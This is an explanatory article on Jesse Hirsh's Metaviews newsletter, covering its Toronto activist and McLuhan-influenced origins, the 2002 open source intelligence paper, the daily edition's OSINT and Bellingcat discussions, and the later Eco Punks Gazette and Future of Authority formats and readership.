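# Jesse Hirsh's Metaviews newsletter: its origins, format and approach to technology

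## Where Metaviews came from: Toronto, McLuhan and media literacy before 2019

Metaviews is a newsletter about technology, media and power by Jesse Hirsh, a Canadian broadcaster, researcher and farmer who also uses the name for his podcast and company. The newsletter ran daily from 2019 to 2022, led to a publication called the Eco Punks Gazette in 2023, and restarted on the publishing platform Substack in October 2024 as *Metaviews: Future of Authority*. Authority here means power that people accept as legitimate. Hirsh was asking who holds it, and why, well before he started the newsletter. Evidence of this comes from an activist network in 1990s Toronto, a 2002 academic paper and some short essays from the mid-2010s.

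In those years Hirsh also explained technology to a general audience on CBC Radio and in a weekly spot on CBC Newsworld, the television news channel of Canada's public broadcaster. He co-hosted an interfaith programme on another channel, Omni Television. In February 2013 the Toronto Star covered the Academy of the Impossible as an experiment in education, and Metaviews now runs its farm-based research under that name. Biographical notes say, without citing a source, that Hirsh studied at the McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology, a University of Toronto centre named after the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, but McLuhan's influence on his work is easier to document.

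### Media as environments

McLuhan, who taught English at the University of Toronto, held that the form of a medium changes people more than the messages it carries. Media ecology studies media as environments that shape perception and behaviour. What people read on a mobile phone matters, for example, but so does the fact that nearly everybody carries one. Friends stop fixing a meeting place in advance, employers expect an answer in the evening, and being out of reach starts to look rude. After a few years hardly anyone notices these changes. McLuhan thought people were poor at seeing the environments they live in, and he used the term "counter-environment" for whatever makes those environments visible again.

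McLuhan mostly had art in mind, but a breakdown can have roughly the same effect. In *Don't Get Caught* (2025), an episode of Hirsh's Metaviews podcast, the guest David Fingrut mentions in passing that his old phone had died that week and that he had begun to wonder how much of his life he could manage without one.

On the page where it describes itself, Metaviews sums up the first of these ideas as "environments teach". It treats media as the conditions that shape perception and agency, with content as only one part. A newsletter written on that assumption has to cover what a platform trains its users to expect, as well as review products. Metaviews' *Intelligence*, the page that introduces the company's archive, describes counter-environments as frameworks for perceiving the present from inside it. McLuhan usually used the term for something people encounter, such as an artist's painting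 or poem. Hirsh shifts the meaning slightly, to a method that an analyst uses.

The archive page also distinguishes intelligence from prediction. It describes the purpose of intelligence as making the invisible visible, so that people can grasp the present before it vanishes into the rear-view mirror (McLuhan's image for the habit of understanding the present through the past). The distinction is a little shaky, because the page also offers to help clients "anticipate discontinuities", and Hirsh made forecasts with specific dates in 2015. Both pages are also recent (the archive lists an entry from February 2026), so they are good evidence of how Hirsh explains his method now but weak evidence that he already thought in these terms in the 1990s.

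### The Toronto Media Collective

Metaviews traces its origin to early media literacy work in Toronto but doesn't name the groups involved. Hirsh has discussed one of them at length, the Toronto Media Collective. He and Fingrut were members, and their podcast conversation about it relies on memory. Hirsh warns at the outset that any account after so long is revisionist. During the recording, he searched the web for proof that the collective had existed and found none, which he blamed on Google.

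Fingrut dates it to 1996–98 and remembers the first gathering, on a 27 February, in a café at University College in the University of Toronto. He calls it a social network that met in person. People met once a month to discuss projects, usually technical or creative ones with a political tinge. Many were students from the city's universities and colleges. Others did as little paid work as possible, which Fingrut says was feasible when a person with enough roommates could live in Toronto on a few hundred dollars a month. Few people had mobile phones and home internet meant dial-up, so people spread news of meetings by flyer, by telephone or face to face.

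The collective did not make decisions as a whole. A member pitched an idea, and whoever liked it formed a small group to carry it out. A popular proposal might attract thirty or forty people, but if nobody joined, the member could do it alone or drop it. Hirsh remembers a lot of political argument among people from across the spectrum, and no consensus. This arrangement avoided the long procedural debates that left-wing groups are known for, but it also meant that the collective could not commit to anything.

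Its slogan was "don't get caught". Some members pasted up posters or altered billboards, and some were also involved in Food Not Bombs, a movement that collects surplus food and serves it in public, sometimes breaking local rules. Membership also overlapped with the Toronto Video Activist Collective, which filmed the police when few people owned cameras and whose recordings of police violence could be used as evidence in activists' defence. Fingrut says the slogan was about anonymity for people who might be breaking rules about property. Hirsh finds that explanation too coy, and thinks the real subject was the encroachment of private interests on public space and the sale of public infrastructure.

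It ended after about two years. For a short time it had counted as a branch of the Canadian Environmental Network's youth wing, which led to a couple of trips to conferences abroad. Fingrut had considered turning it into a non-profit, but nobody in the group of volunteers, friends and, Hirsh adds, some enemies could say who should draw a salary and who should pay it. Hirsh prefers to say that it expired, as something with a beginning, a middle and an end.

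Some of its energy went into Reclaim the Streets, a British form of protest in which crowds turned a road into a party. Fingrut recalls about three in Toronto, roughly two years apart, the first in 1996. At one, a giant web of coloured cloth covered an intersection. At another, the environmental activist Tooker Gomberg, a former Edmonton councillor, brought a truckload of sod and laid a park among the bank towers at York and King. Grass on a downtown intersection makes people notice that the street is normally for cars, so it could be called a counter-environment, though neither Fingrut nor Hirsh uses that word. Hirsh sees the parties as a small, perhaps unintended rebellion against the internet at the height of the dot-com boom, a way to insist that politics still needed people to gather in person.

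Hirsh himself had not turned away from the internet. He also belonged to an internet group close to the collective, and he remembers the late 1990s as the start of a media revolution, when zines and websites let people make things they couldn't have made ten years earlier. Media literacy in this setting meant making media as much as criticising it. The collective never settled how an open group can keep going, and Hirsh next took up that problem in an academic journal.

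### Open source intelligence, 2002

*Open Source Intelligence* (Stalder and Hirsh, 2002) defines open source intelligence as the gathering and analysis of information by the collaborative principles of the open source software movement, whose programmers publish their code for others to use and improve. It lists four such principles: peer review, authority based on reputation rather than sanctions, free sharing of the results, and flexible levels of involvement. Intelligence services use the term differently, to mean useful information from public sources such as newspapers, phone books and price lists. Hirsh and Felix Stalder, a media researcher, presented an early version of the paper at a conference in Zagreb in May 2002, and the online journal First Monday published it on 3 June.

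The argument depends mainly on how authority works in open projects. Members grant influence to people whose contributions they respect, and they can withdraw it. A leader has to keep persuading members because he or she can do little to coerce them. Everyone has a copy of what the group has made, and dissatisfied members can take it in another direction, which programmers call forking. Peer review on its own tends to favour established members, as it does in universities, but open projects offset this by letting anyone in and by accepting contributions as small as a single correction.

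Stalder and Hirsh test this on three cases. One is nettime, an e-mail list that cultural producers and media activists started at the Venice Biennale in 1995 and that had 2,500 subscribers by March 2002. It ran without moderators for almost three years, until spam and quarrels threatened to overwhelm it. Moderators then began to approve or delete each message without members seeing the process, and members complained of censorship. In February 2000 the list gained a second channel, nettime-bold, that carried every message before selection. Members could now compare the two channels and run a rival selection. None had done so, but Stalder and Hirsh thought the possibility had turned the moderators from exclusive decision makers into "trusted filters". The hierarchy remained because the software allowed only two roles, subscriber and moderator, and only two decisions, approve or delete.

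By the end of March 2002, Wikipedia was a little over a year old and had more than 27,000 articles and close to 1,200 registered users. Its parent project, Nupedia, had experts review each article and was advancing at what Stalder and Hirsh called a glacial pace. On Wikipedia, any reader could change a page immediately, and others could use the stored history to undo the damage. Its one paid organiser, Larry Sanger, had resigned that January when the money ran out. The project carried on without trouble, which fits the claim that his influence had rested on reputation alone. Stalder and Hirsh had reservations about quality. They wrote that many articles had an "undergraduate" feel and that it remained to be seen whether the project would move beyond that level.

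The third case was NoLogo.org. After the success of *No Logo*, her book against corporate branding, Naomi Klein was receiving more e-mail than she could answer, and she wanted readers to talk to one another directly. The site used Slashcode, the software of the technology news site Slashdot. Users earned points, called karma, for good contributions, and with enough points they could grade other people's comments. A comment's score, from −1 to +5, was the average of several moderators' grades. Low-scoring comments stayed on the site, and each reader chose the lowest score to display. Users lost their moderating rights when they stopped contributing, and the most trusted users graded the moderators. About 3,000 people registered in the first year.

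Stalder and Hirsh concluded that "self-organization needs some help". They argued that openness decays under spam and quarrels unless someone designs against them, and that the design of the software determines who can hold which kind of authority. This is close to "environments teach", though they cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who compared code to architecture, rather than McLuhan. They also named two unsolved problems, scale and money. Wikipedia relied on server space from a search company, and Klein's royalties paid for NoLogo.org.

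*Open Source Intelligence* gives limited evidence for its theory. All three projects were active and growing when Stalder and Hirsh wrote, and they studied no failed project in the same detail. Stalder also had ties to nettime, having co-edited its 1999 anthology. The projects' later histories provide a rough test of the theory. In a newsletter issue with the same title, Hirsh (2021) noted that nettime and Wikipedia were still going and NoLogo "not so much". The article had admired NoLogo's moderation most, but clever rules for sharing authority were evidently not enough by themselves to keep the site alive.

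Vecam's dictionary entry *Open Source Intelligence* credits the article with the first use of the phrase in the collaborative sense. Hirsh went further in 2021. By his own account, a Google Scholar search for the phrase showed the article to be the oldest and most cited result. The older meaning is still in use alongside the collaborative one, and Hirsh's later writing uses both.

### Essays of 2015 and 2016

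The Metaviews archive lists four pieces from the years just before the newsletter, though some of the platforms that originally hosted them may no longer exist. Two from July 2015 offer advice, one to struggling media executives and one to "humans who wish to govern". The other two show how Hirsh argued about power at the time.

Metaviews' *Toronto is a failed state* (2015) judges a prosperous city by the criteria that the Fund for Peace, a research organisation, uses to rank fragile countries. Hirsh's example of lost control over territory is the condominium boom, which Toronto could not plan or restrain. His example of eroded legitimate authority to make collective decisions is decades of transit plans that the city could not stick to. The criterion of failing public services applies to a city with little change. For the last criterion, standing among other states, he has to replace the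 international community with the national one so that Toronto's weak influence in Ottawa counts. The criteria fit Toronto loosely, and Hirsh concedes that the city has no visible warlords and no regular looting.

The stronger part of the essay describes what happens when a subway line closes. Gridlock spreads, drivers start to break the law, and cyclists and pedestrians follow their example. Hirsh asks what would happen if that mood lasted all summer and people decided that the city's authority no longer mattered. He expected the Pan American Games, due that July, to bring this about, and wrote that they would completely overwhelm the transport network. The essay contains almost nothing about digital technology, but it treats authority much as the 2002 article did, as something people grant and can take back. Hirsh also added two readers' replies to the text, which suits a newsletter. One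 was about police conduct at Toronto's G20 summit.

*The United States of Uber* (Hirsh, 2016) focuses on technology. It appeared on 6 April, six days after the court ruling it discusses. The plaintiff in an antitrust suit accused Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, of organising a price-fixing conspiracy among drivers. The defence argued that it was physically impossible for hundreds of thousands of independent drivers to conspire. Judge Jed Rakoff answered that getting so many people to accept the same terms through a phone was exactly what Uber was good at. He also cited the case of Silk Road, an online drug market, to argue that automation comes from human design. Hirsh concludes that people who build an automated system remain responsible for what it does.

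He then turns to research by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who monitored drivers' online forums and interviewed drivers. They found that the company managed drivers through a combination of algorithms, customer service staff, passengers and ratings, and knew far more than the drivers did. Hirsh describes the algorithm's role as persuasive, if not coercive, and considers it a reason to doubt that drivers are independent contractors. Uber's ratings helped the company direct people it did not call employees, which is nearly the reverse of the 2002 article's account of NoLogo.org, where ratings spread authority among users, who could also rate the people rating them. Hirsh does not make this comparison himself. Most of the essay consists of long quotations with a few sentences of his own between them, a format the newsletter would keep.

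It is unclear whether he was already publishing as Metaviews. The archive files these essays under that name, but it is a later collection. Hirsh recorded his own history of the project in January 2025, as episode 16 of the podcast. The episode notes in Play Podcasts' *Metaviews to the Future* list the project's origins and milestones as topics but don't give a year. The earliest firm date is October 2019, when a newsletter issue that Hirsh later quoted welcomed readers to the "Metaviews intelligence network". That was two years before Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta. Hirsh told Fingrut on the Metaviews podcast that the resemblance still embarrasses him a little, but that he would rather reclaim the word than give it up.

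## The daily newsletter, 2019 to 2022

Hirsh gave the years of the daily edition but not the months in Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 45*, from the autumn of 2024, so it is unclear exactly when the edition began or stopped. Even over the shortest period those dates allow, from the end of October 2019 to the start of January 2022, five issues a week would come to more than 500. He gives no count, and the newsletter may not have appeared that often.

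Few of those issues are easy to find now. The Metaviews archive page, which describes its contents as a trail for future generations, lists nothing between April 2016 and January 2025, so it omits the entire daily run. Hirsh's personal website has one issue from January 2021, which contains a long extract from the October 2019 issue. Much of what follows relies on that page.

It is also unclear which service first carried the newsletter or why Hirsh stopped. He mentions neither in the Gazette, but he writes there that "there's a certain rhythm in putting out a daily", and he chose to restart Metaviews separately rather than publish the Gazette more often. So the pace may not have been why he stopped, though he could have missed it and still found it tiring. He also calls the earlier approach "blue sky", in contrast to the restart's single theme of authority.

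Hirsh writes as "we" throughout the January 2021 issue but names no editor or co-writer. According to Play Podcasts, the podcast had reached episode 15 by 21 August 2021, then stopped for more than three years. The newsletter continued for at least a few months after the podcast stopped.

Vasiliki Bednar of the website Regs2Riches was a guest twice in July 2021. According to the episode description, Bednar proposed in the first conversation that governments build their own platforms. These could match school boards with substitute teachers, patients with psychotherapists, and medical graduates with residencies, much as Uber matches passengers with drivers. Hirsh had complained in 2016 about Uber's power over its drivers, and Bednar's proposal was at least the outline of an alternative. The second conversation was about governments that copy other places' policies without adapting them.

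Other guests that summer included Alberto Cottica of the Science Fiction Economics Lab, which uses fiction to imagine other economic systems, and a Twitch streamer called Business_Daddy, who discussed how social media platforms presume users guilty and give them no chance to prove otherwise. The episode descriptions don't connect any of these people with writing the newsletter.

### The issue of January 2021

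On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. According to Marketplace's *The tech legacy of tracking the Jan 6 insurrectionists*, police and internet sleuths identified hundreds of them in the following weeks, with millions of images, videos, messages and pieces of location data to go through.

Hirsh devoted one issue to efforts to piece together the attack. He begins the next day's issue, "Open Source Intelligence", subtitled "What we do and why", by noting that the previous one had relied partly on open source intelligence. He refers readers to an earlier issue, on the historian as hacker, for more active kinds of search. Then he asks what happens when people draw conclusions from flimsy information.

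For the first answer, he quotes three paragraphs from a news article. The article traces open source intelligence to the Second World War and gives examples such as spotting burned villages in Myanmar and showing that Russia had bombed hospitals in Syria. It also describes how Twitter users, two days after the Capitol attack, identified two men who had carried plastic restraints, and how the FBI then arrested them.

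After two short paragraphs of comment, Hirsh pastes in the abstract of the 2002 article he wrote with Stalder. He points to a recent discussion that Stalder had started on the nettime list, writes "We digress", and moves on to Bellingcat, a group that uses publicly available data to investigate wars and crimes. He introduces it through a review of a book by its founder, Eliot Higgins. He then gives Bellingcat's description of itself, disagrees with it, and includes the extract from October 2019. He ends by inviting members to ask for whatever they would like.

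The issue is a little under 1,500 words, and more than half of it is quotation. Two of the five quoted passages are Hirsh's own earlier work. Quoting must have helped him meet a daily deadline, since it is quick and he could open with a passage from the previous day's issue. It also lets readers see for themselves some of the material he is reacting to.

Hirsh also passes on other people's mistakes. The book review mentions a 2018 mass murder at a Texas synagogue that never happened. The reviewer seems to have merged two shootings from 2019, one at a synagogue in Poway, California, and the other at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Hirsh reprinted the sentence without comment in an issue that warns against unreliable information.

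It is hard to judge from a single complete issue how typical it was, and this one, in which Hirsh explains what Metaviews is for, may have quoted him more than most. But his 2016 essay on Uber already relied on long quotations, and the October 2019 extract similarly addresses the reader directly, asks strings of questions and requests suggestions. Links back to earlier issues were probably common too, since by January 2021 Hirsh had many to draw on.

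### The risk of naming the wrong person

According to the news article in the January issue, the speed that makes open source intelligence effective also makes blunders and bias more likely, and people have published private details of the innocent after terrorist attacks, protests and mass shootings. For example, users of the discussion site Reddit wrongly linked a missing student to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

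Hirsh comments on this only briefly. He writes that anyone with so powerful a method has a responsibility to act ethically, or morally, and immediately adds that ethics and morals are subjective. That gives little protection to someone who is wrongly named and whose employer then gets a hundred angry phone calls. That person needs a correction from someone who accepts that issuing corrections is part of the job. Hirsh proposes no procedure for checking a name before publication or withdrawing it afterwards, although peer review was one of the principles he and Stalder set out in 2002.

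Later evidence suggests that the public helped investigators. *January 6th*, a review by the advocacy group S.T.O.P., covers 146 people who pleaded guilty in connection with the attack. Prosecutors' records show tips from the public in 104 of these cases and facial recognition in only three. The result suits the group's campaign against surveillance technology, but the gap is very wide.

It is less clear how many of those tips count as open source intelligence, because a tip can come from a volunteer who has compared hundreds of photographs or from a former colleague who recognised a face on the evening news. Guilty pleas are also a poor measure of mistakes, because people whom strangers wrongly accused online would not normally appear among them. The figures support Hirsh's description of the search as open and widespread, but his question about errors remains open.

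### Bellingcat and journalism

Higgins, a British blogger, founded Bellingcat in 2014. Its investigators might take a video from social media, match the buildings and hills in it to satellite images, and publish each step so that others can repeat the work. The reviewer whom Hirsh quotes credits the group with identifying the men who poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Bellingcat established that the two suspects were Russian military intelligence officers, although they had told Russian state television that they were tourists visiting the cathedral. It later identified the security service agents who had tried to kill the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

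Hirsh calls this work important and valuable, and thinks Metaviews should do more to explore and share it. But he says Bellingcat regards open source intelligence as "the evolution of journalism", whereas Metaviews regards it as "a departure from journalism".

The Bellingcat passage he quotes makes a slightly looser claim. It describes an independent collective of "researchers, investigators and citizen journalists", with staff and contributors in more than 20 countries, whose work combines journalism with forensic research, advanced technology, transparency and accountability. Hirsh writes earlier that open source intelligence means different things to a journalist and to an intelligence analyst, with a spectrum of meanings between them. On that view, some of it is still journalism, and "departure" describes where Hirsh wants to take Metaviews better than it describes the whole field.

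The reason he gives most directly is advertising. He argues that Bellingcat will find it difficult to keep to an ethical approach in an economy that values attention and delivers it to advertisers. Bellingcat doesn't sell advertising, though, and depends largely on grants, donations and fees for training workshops. Hirsh partly anticipates this objection when he says that the group does not exist in a vacuum. Its findings reach most people through newspapers and social networks that do sell advertising, and those outlets prefer a story that names an assassin to a detailed account of how a chemical weapon crossed a border. That pressure is real but indirect, and it can't be what distinguishes Bellingcat from Metaviews, which had to find readers in the same economy.

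Hirsh also implies a second reason. He says that Metaviews' research had recently led it to argue against the neutrality of data and for the benefit of emotion in thinking, and to question what he calls "the democratic church of journalism". He doesn't explain the connection in this issue, but presumably it is that if data are never neutral, and feeling helps people to understand things, then a reporter's claim to stand outside the story is partly a matter of faith, and a writer who admits to wanting something may be more honest than the reporter. This is a better argument than the one about advertising, because it would still hold if every newspaper were funded by subscriptions. But it is only an argument against claiming to be neutral, and Bellingcat can give up that claim entirely and still ask readers to check its satellite images.

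Hirsh expects journalists to see Metaviews as advocacy or even activism, and says he likes to joke that "it's closer to propaganda". The joke comes shortly after a quotation from Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, accusing Bellingcat of working with intelligence services to influence public opinion. Higgins denies this. He has to, because Bellingcat accuses named people of murder, and readers won't trust its evidence if they think somebody planted it. Hirsh can joke about his own work this way because he mostly offers interpretation, which readers can judge for themselves. If Metaviews had started naming people in the Capitol crowd, the joke would have given readers good reason to doubt its identifications.

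### "We're all spies now"

Hirsh prefers to call Metaviews an open source intelligence network, and he explains the term by referring back to an October 2019 issue titled "We're all spies now". The title is based on the idea that in a surveillance society everyone watches everyone else. Alongside Big Brother there are "little brothers and little sisters with our eyes open". He asks who receives all this information and what they do with it.

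In the 2019 issue, Hirsh treats the large platforms as intelligence agencies with crowds of unpaid staff. In his account, a Facebook user is also an agent for Facebook, and Twitter has "turned" journalists, politicians and celebrities, the word spies use for recruiting someone from the other side. Reddit fits the comparison most easily because its users carry out investigations together, which Hirsh adds may or may not be accurate. The comparison describes how platforms collect information well, since a person who posts a holiday photograph tells the company where they were and who was with them, whether or not they meant to report anything. It describes the platforms' purpose less well, because an intelligence agency normally gathers information for a government, while Facebook mainly wants to sell advertising.

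Hirsh then asks readers who they are spying for, and hopes that it is themselves, their friends or their family. At Metaviews, he writes, "we try to spy for each other", like a mutual aid network. In mutual aid, people meet one another's needs directly, without a charity or a government in between, as when neighbours take turns to fetch groceries. In a newsletter, a nurse might tell Hirsh that a hospital has started to use a new scheduling program, and a few days later a teacher might read about it and recognise the same program at school. Each would have learned something from the other that neither employer had announced.

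This depends on readers sending things in. Hirsh tells them that by reading they have already joined, and that "hopefully" they are giving feedback, which suggests that he couldn't count on it. He also had more control than his readers, since he chose what to publish and neither issue mentions a way for members to see what others had sent or to check his selection, as nettime's subscribers could through its second channel.

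He seems to have noticed the problem. In January 2021 he admits that Metaviews, like many intelligence networks, has been content to stay in the shadows, and asks whether an open source network should be more open. He answers "We'll try!", with a winking face, and tells readers that they should be more open too. He says Metaviews is there to serve its members, and asks anyone who wants particular content, salons (gatherings for conversation), videos, stunts or events to let him know. He doesn't say how many members there were, whether they paid, or how often salons had taken place.

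Metaviews kept the vocabulary after the daily edition ended. It still describes itself as an open source intelligence agency, and in *180*, an issue published after the restart, Hirsh calls participation "our ultimate mission" and reminds members that he expects it of them.

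## From the Eco Punks Gazette to Future of Authority, 2023 to 2026: format and readers

At least eight months after the daily edition stopped, Hirsh's company began publishing the Eco Punks Gazette on the newsletter platform beehiiv. Its motto was "Understanding ecosystems with attitude", and it treated health care, celebrity podcasts and the search business as ecosystems, as well as farms. The third of its 48 issues came out on 28 September 2023, according to its *Trust* page. It was a weekly then, so the first issue probably appeared on 14 September.

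Each issue was a digest of short items. The Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 2* opens with a physical therapist who says that she will never go out of business as long as there is CrossFit, then turns to people who treat themselves because they can't get a doctor's appointment. It also covers the American antitrust case against Google, a profile of the podcaster Bobbi Althoff as "notable punk", a book of short stories by T. C. Boyle and a podcast episode about the benefits of music. One item follows up an earlier piece on murals, after a reader, Mary Anne Powers, apparently wrote in to point out that her husband had designed one of them. This is a very small example of the kind of exchange Hirsh had hoped for in 2019, when he wrote of readers spying for each other.

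The Eco Punks Gazette's December issue, *Issue 13*, has much the same mixture. It covers Elon Musk's insults to advertisers, the decline of advertising and the British spy series *Slow Horses*. Its notable punk is Miho Nakata, a Japanese runner who covered 270 kilometres in 24 hours, beating the world record by 246 metres.

The Gazette was also more of a group effort than the daily edition seems to have been. Bylines on its *AI* page and other topic pages credit Jeanette Herrle, an agroecologist, as co-writer of five issues in early 2024, and Sherida Ryan as co-writer of one. Readers could meet the team at salons, which took place every week until late November 2023, when *Issue 12* announced the first week without one. The previous week's salon had been about rudeness.

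The newsletter came out weekly until December, then more often. Issue 17 appeared on 28 December, as the Eco Punks Gazette's *Climate* page shows, and Issue 29 on 15 February 2024, an average of about one issue every four days. Publication was slowing by the spring, and Hirsh published only seven issues in the six months after 26 April.

### The restart and the "lens of authority"

In Issue 45 of the Eco Punks Gazette, on 27 October 2024, Hirsh admitted that it had more or less become a monthly and said he hoped to make it weekly again. He also announced that Metaviews had returned on Substack. He wanted to publish a daily newsletter again without changing the Gazette's schedule. Subscribers to a weekly digest might not have wanted a daily email, although he doesn't give that as a reason.

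Two more issues of the Gazette followed within three weeks, then a last one on 15 January 2025. That last issue, *Issue 48*, partly advertised the Gazette's successor, Future of Authority, with highlights from it and the news that the podcast was back. The Gazette had asked thirteen months earlier whether advertising was dying, but the longest item in *Issue 48* recommends Podmatch, a service that pairs podcast hosts with guests, in language that is hard to distinguish from advertising copy.

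Hirsh's other reason for a separate newsletter was editorial. The new Metaviews would keep its broad view, "but with the lens of authority". He explained this in *Contemplating the Future of Authority*, Metaviews' undated welcome to new subscribers. It lists eight subjects, six of them phrased as questions: machines as decision makers, trust in institutions, popularity on social media, digital democracy, corporate accountability, the decline of expertise, surveillance, and self-governing communities. Most of them relate to the question Hirsh and Stalder had asked about e-mail lists and wikis in 2002.

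The later issues are less tentative and range more widely. Titles and subtitles from 2025 include "The Algorithm Does Not Exist", "There is no such thing as race" and "Reclaiming the Commons is the Fight of our Time". Canada, food and war became regular topics, though none of them is on the list of eight subjects. Only two of the twelve issues from no. 202 to no. 213 have the word "authority" in the title or subtitle. The lens of authority may exclude very little, since nearly any dispute involves somebody's claim to be obeyed.

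Future of Authority left out the Gazette's lighter material. The Gazette could cover an ultrarunning record or a good spy series because somebody on the team liked it, but in the new newsletter a subject has to come with an argument about power. No. 247, for example, is about food, and it opens with the complaint that people treat food as just another consumer choice when it is the material foundation of a society.

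### How an issue is built

An issue of Future of Authority has a number, a title, a subtitle and, usually, one essay. The site's menu offers three tags, Hacking, Authoritarianism and Commons (resources that people share and manage together). An issue can have more than one tag. No. 196, "Jailbreaking Tesla", appears on both the Hacking and Commons pages. Hirsh applies the tags loosely, so a reader who relied on them would miss a good deal. No. 204, for example, has "hacking" in its subtitle but is missing from the Hacking page.

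Nos. 263 and 288 have none of the long quotations found in the daily edition. Both are continuous essays in Hirsh's own voice, roughly 700 and 1,100 words long, with no pasted article and no closing list of recommended links. The new form is easier to read and requires Hirsh to make the whole argument himself, but readers can no longer compare his comments with the material behind them. In no. 263, for example, he makes sweeping statements about the state of institutions and includes nothing to check them against.

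Three issues from June 2025 take other forms. According to its subtitle, no. 199, "The Abolition of Economic Value", contains three dialogues on what cannot be measured. No. 202 describes a day in the life of an economy based on care, and no. 209, "We Measure Time with the Wind Now", consists of "dispatches from the near future". The approach resembles that of the Science Fiction Economics Lab, whose Alberto Cottica appeared on the podcast in 2021. Fiction lets a writer go beyond arguing that prices are a poor measure of worth and show, for example, who looks after children when nobody is paid to do it. Dialogue lets a second speaker raise objections.

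### Pace

Dividing the difference between two issue numbers by the time between their dates gives the newsletter's average publication rate for that period.

| Issues | Dates | Days | Issues per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 to 182 | 19 March to 19 May 2025 | 61 | 5.4 |
| 182 to 213 | 19 May to 4 July 2025 | 46 | 4.7 |
| 214 to 245 | 7 July to 8 November 2025 | 124 | 1.75 |
| 245 to 270 | 8 November 2025 to 16 January 2026 | 69 | 2.5 |
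| 270 to 302 | 16 January to 23 April 2026 | 97 | 2.3 |

No. 135 came out less than six months after the October 2024 restart, so if the numbering began then, the first few months must have been at least as busy as the spring of 2025. The "daily" issues mostly came out on weekdays. Hirsh published one a day from Monday 16 to Friday 20 June 2025, then three the following week.

The pace dropped sharply in July 2025, and Hirsh doesn't explain why in nos. 263 or 288. Summer is a busy season on a farm, but the pace only partly recovered in the winter. The averages also don't show short bursts, such as nos. 297 and 298, which came out on consecutive days in April 2026. In late 2025, the newsletter directory Reletter still described *Metaviews* as daily, when its four latest issues had come out one to three days apart.

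The highest-numbered issue on the Hacking page is No. 302, of 23 April 2026, but that page omits issues with other tags, so there may be later ones. By June the company had another regular publication, *Pressure Systems*, which monitors outside sources for signs of strain in areas such as infrastructure and food. Metaviews' *Start Here* page calls it the company's "live recurring intelligence product" and presents essays as part of an archive, along with "rescued material from earlier platforms". It is unclear whether *Pressure Systems* was meant to replace the newsletter or run beside it.

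### The podcast

The podcast, *Metaviews to the Future*, returned in January 2025 and followed a similar pattern. Play Podcasts lists 57 episodes for that year, all but three of them released by 9 July. Episodes typically last just under an hour, and most are unscripted conversations between Hirsh and a guest. Several guests appeared more than once, including Mike Oppenheim, Ted Whetstone and the technologist Russell McOrmond. Herrle hosted an episode about growing food in cities.

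In the finale of the second season that July, Hirsh said the third would "lean in and accelerate", but only four more episodes had appeared by February 2026. Two were recordings of salons, one on nature and one on language. In the language salon, participants argued over whether animals have language. Another episode was his keynote at an event on the future of Ontario's food system.

Some of the conversations led to newsletter issues. On 19 May 2025 Hirsh released an episode in which he and McOrmond imagined a news service by and for neurodivergent people, and on the same day he published no. 182, in which he argued for one. An issue could also lead to an episode. The February 2026 episode, a ten-minute recording without a guest, is about whether modern militaries are fit for modern wars and has the same title as an issue from the previous November.

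### Literacy, the farm and art

Hirsh gives his fullest account of the newsletter in Metaviews *263*, "If You're Reading This", which probably dates from the last weeks of 2025. He writes for people who sense that something basic is shifting and who find the usual explanations dishonest, hysterical or designed to keep them passive. For them, he says, political, media, technological and emotional literacy is a form of survival. He wants readers to understand, whether or not they agree with him.

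In this account, people need literacy in the systems around them before they can decide whose authority to accept. A farmer whose tractor won't start after an unauthorised repair has to know a little about software to see that the manufacturer has made a rule, and a little about politics to see that the rule could change. Emotional literacy is the most unusual of the four kinds. It follows from what Hirsh wrote in January 2021 about how emotion benefits thinking, and here he refers to "the emotional weather of power".

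He also says the work is based on a working "knowledge farm", where he tests ideas about technology, autonomy and care against soil, weather, animals and failure. He writes that systems on a farm either work or don't, and that authority collapses if it doesn't earn legitimacy.

The first half of that is convincing. A sensor that stops working in the rain is no use. The second half is doubtful, because governments that few people believe in have lasted for decades, and Hirsh himself says in the same issue that institutions go on speaking with confidence after people have stopped believing them. He also gives no example of an idea that he dropped because it failed on the farm. On the podcast, at least, he has tended to use farm life for comparisons. In one episode, he and Oppenheim use herds, where no animal stays in the middle for long, to suggest that the political centre is a myth. It is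 a good image, but it isn't evidence about voters.

Hirsh calls Future of Authority an art project as much as analysis, in the tradition of the artist as antennae, who picks up changes before other people notice them. The phrase goes back to the poet Ezra Pound, and McLuhan liked to quote it. Hirsh says the project isn't about forecasting, but he hopes to sense patterns before they become policy or catastrophe, which at least resembles forecasting. Calling the work art also makes it harder to hold to account, because nobody can show that a mood was wrong.

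However, he asks readers to email challenges and corrections, saying that authority nobody can question isn't worth defending. That is more than he offered in January 2021. He doesn't say whether he publishes the corrections.

### Who reads it

In Metaviews' *The Future of Authority*, a short description on his own website, Hirsh offers the newsletter to "futurists, thinkers, and changemakers", terms broad enough to fit almost any conference audience. No. 263 has a more colourful list of readers, which includes marginalised radicals, "post-establishment elites", policy wonks, media hacks, "open-source spooks" and insiders who no longer trust their own institutions. In Metaviews' *288*, from early 2026, he adds farmers, technologists, "weirdos and wise guys". He may well know such people, since he has met readers at salons for years. But such descriptions also flatter readers, and he gives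 no numbers.

Little public evidence shows how many people read the newsletter. Every issue is free, according to Reletter, which shows subscriber figures only to its paying customers. Hirsh doesn't give a figure in either issue. Likes are public, and the two tag pages, the July 2025 listing and Reletter together show them for 38 issues between March 2025 and April 2026. They range from 4 to 17 per issue, with a median of 9. Comments and shares are mostly in single figures.

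At least a dozen or so people have liked an issue, and some were still doing so after 300 issues. But the like counts are a poor guide to the total number of readers. If one reader in twenty liked an issue, nine likes would mean 180 readers, and if one in two hundred did, it would mean 1,800. Many people read a newsletter in their e-mail and never visit the site. The counts also don't show whether the same nine people like every issue or a different nine each time.

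Comparing one issue with another is a little safer, though a gap of three or four likes could easily be chance. The two most popular of the 38, no. 135 and no. 246, are both about Canada's future. The three experimental pieces of June 2025 got 8, 10 and 12 likes, so readers seem to have liked them about as much as the ordinary essays. On Hirsh's Hacking page, the five issues from March to May 2025 have 12 to 17 likes each, and the seven since then have 7 to 9. Readers may have tired of hacking rather than of the newsletter, since no. 246 got 15 likes in late 2025.

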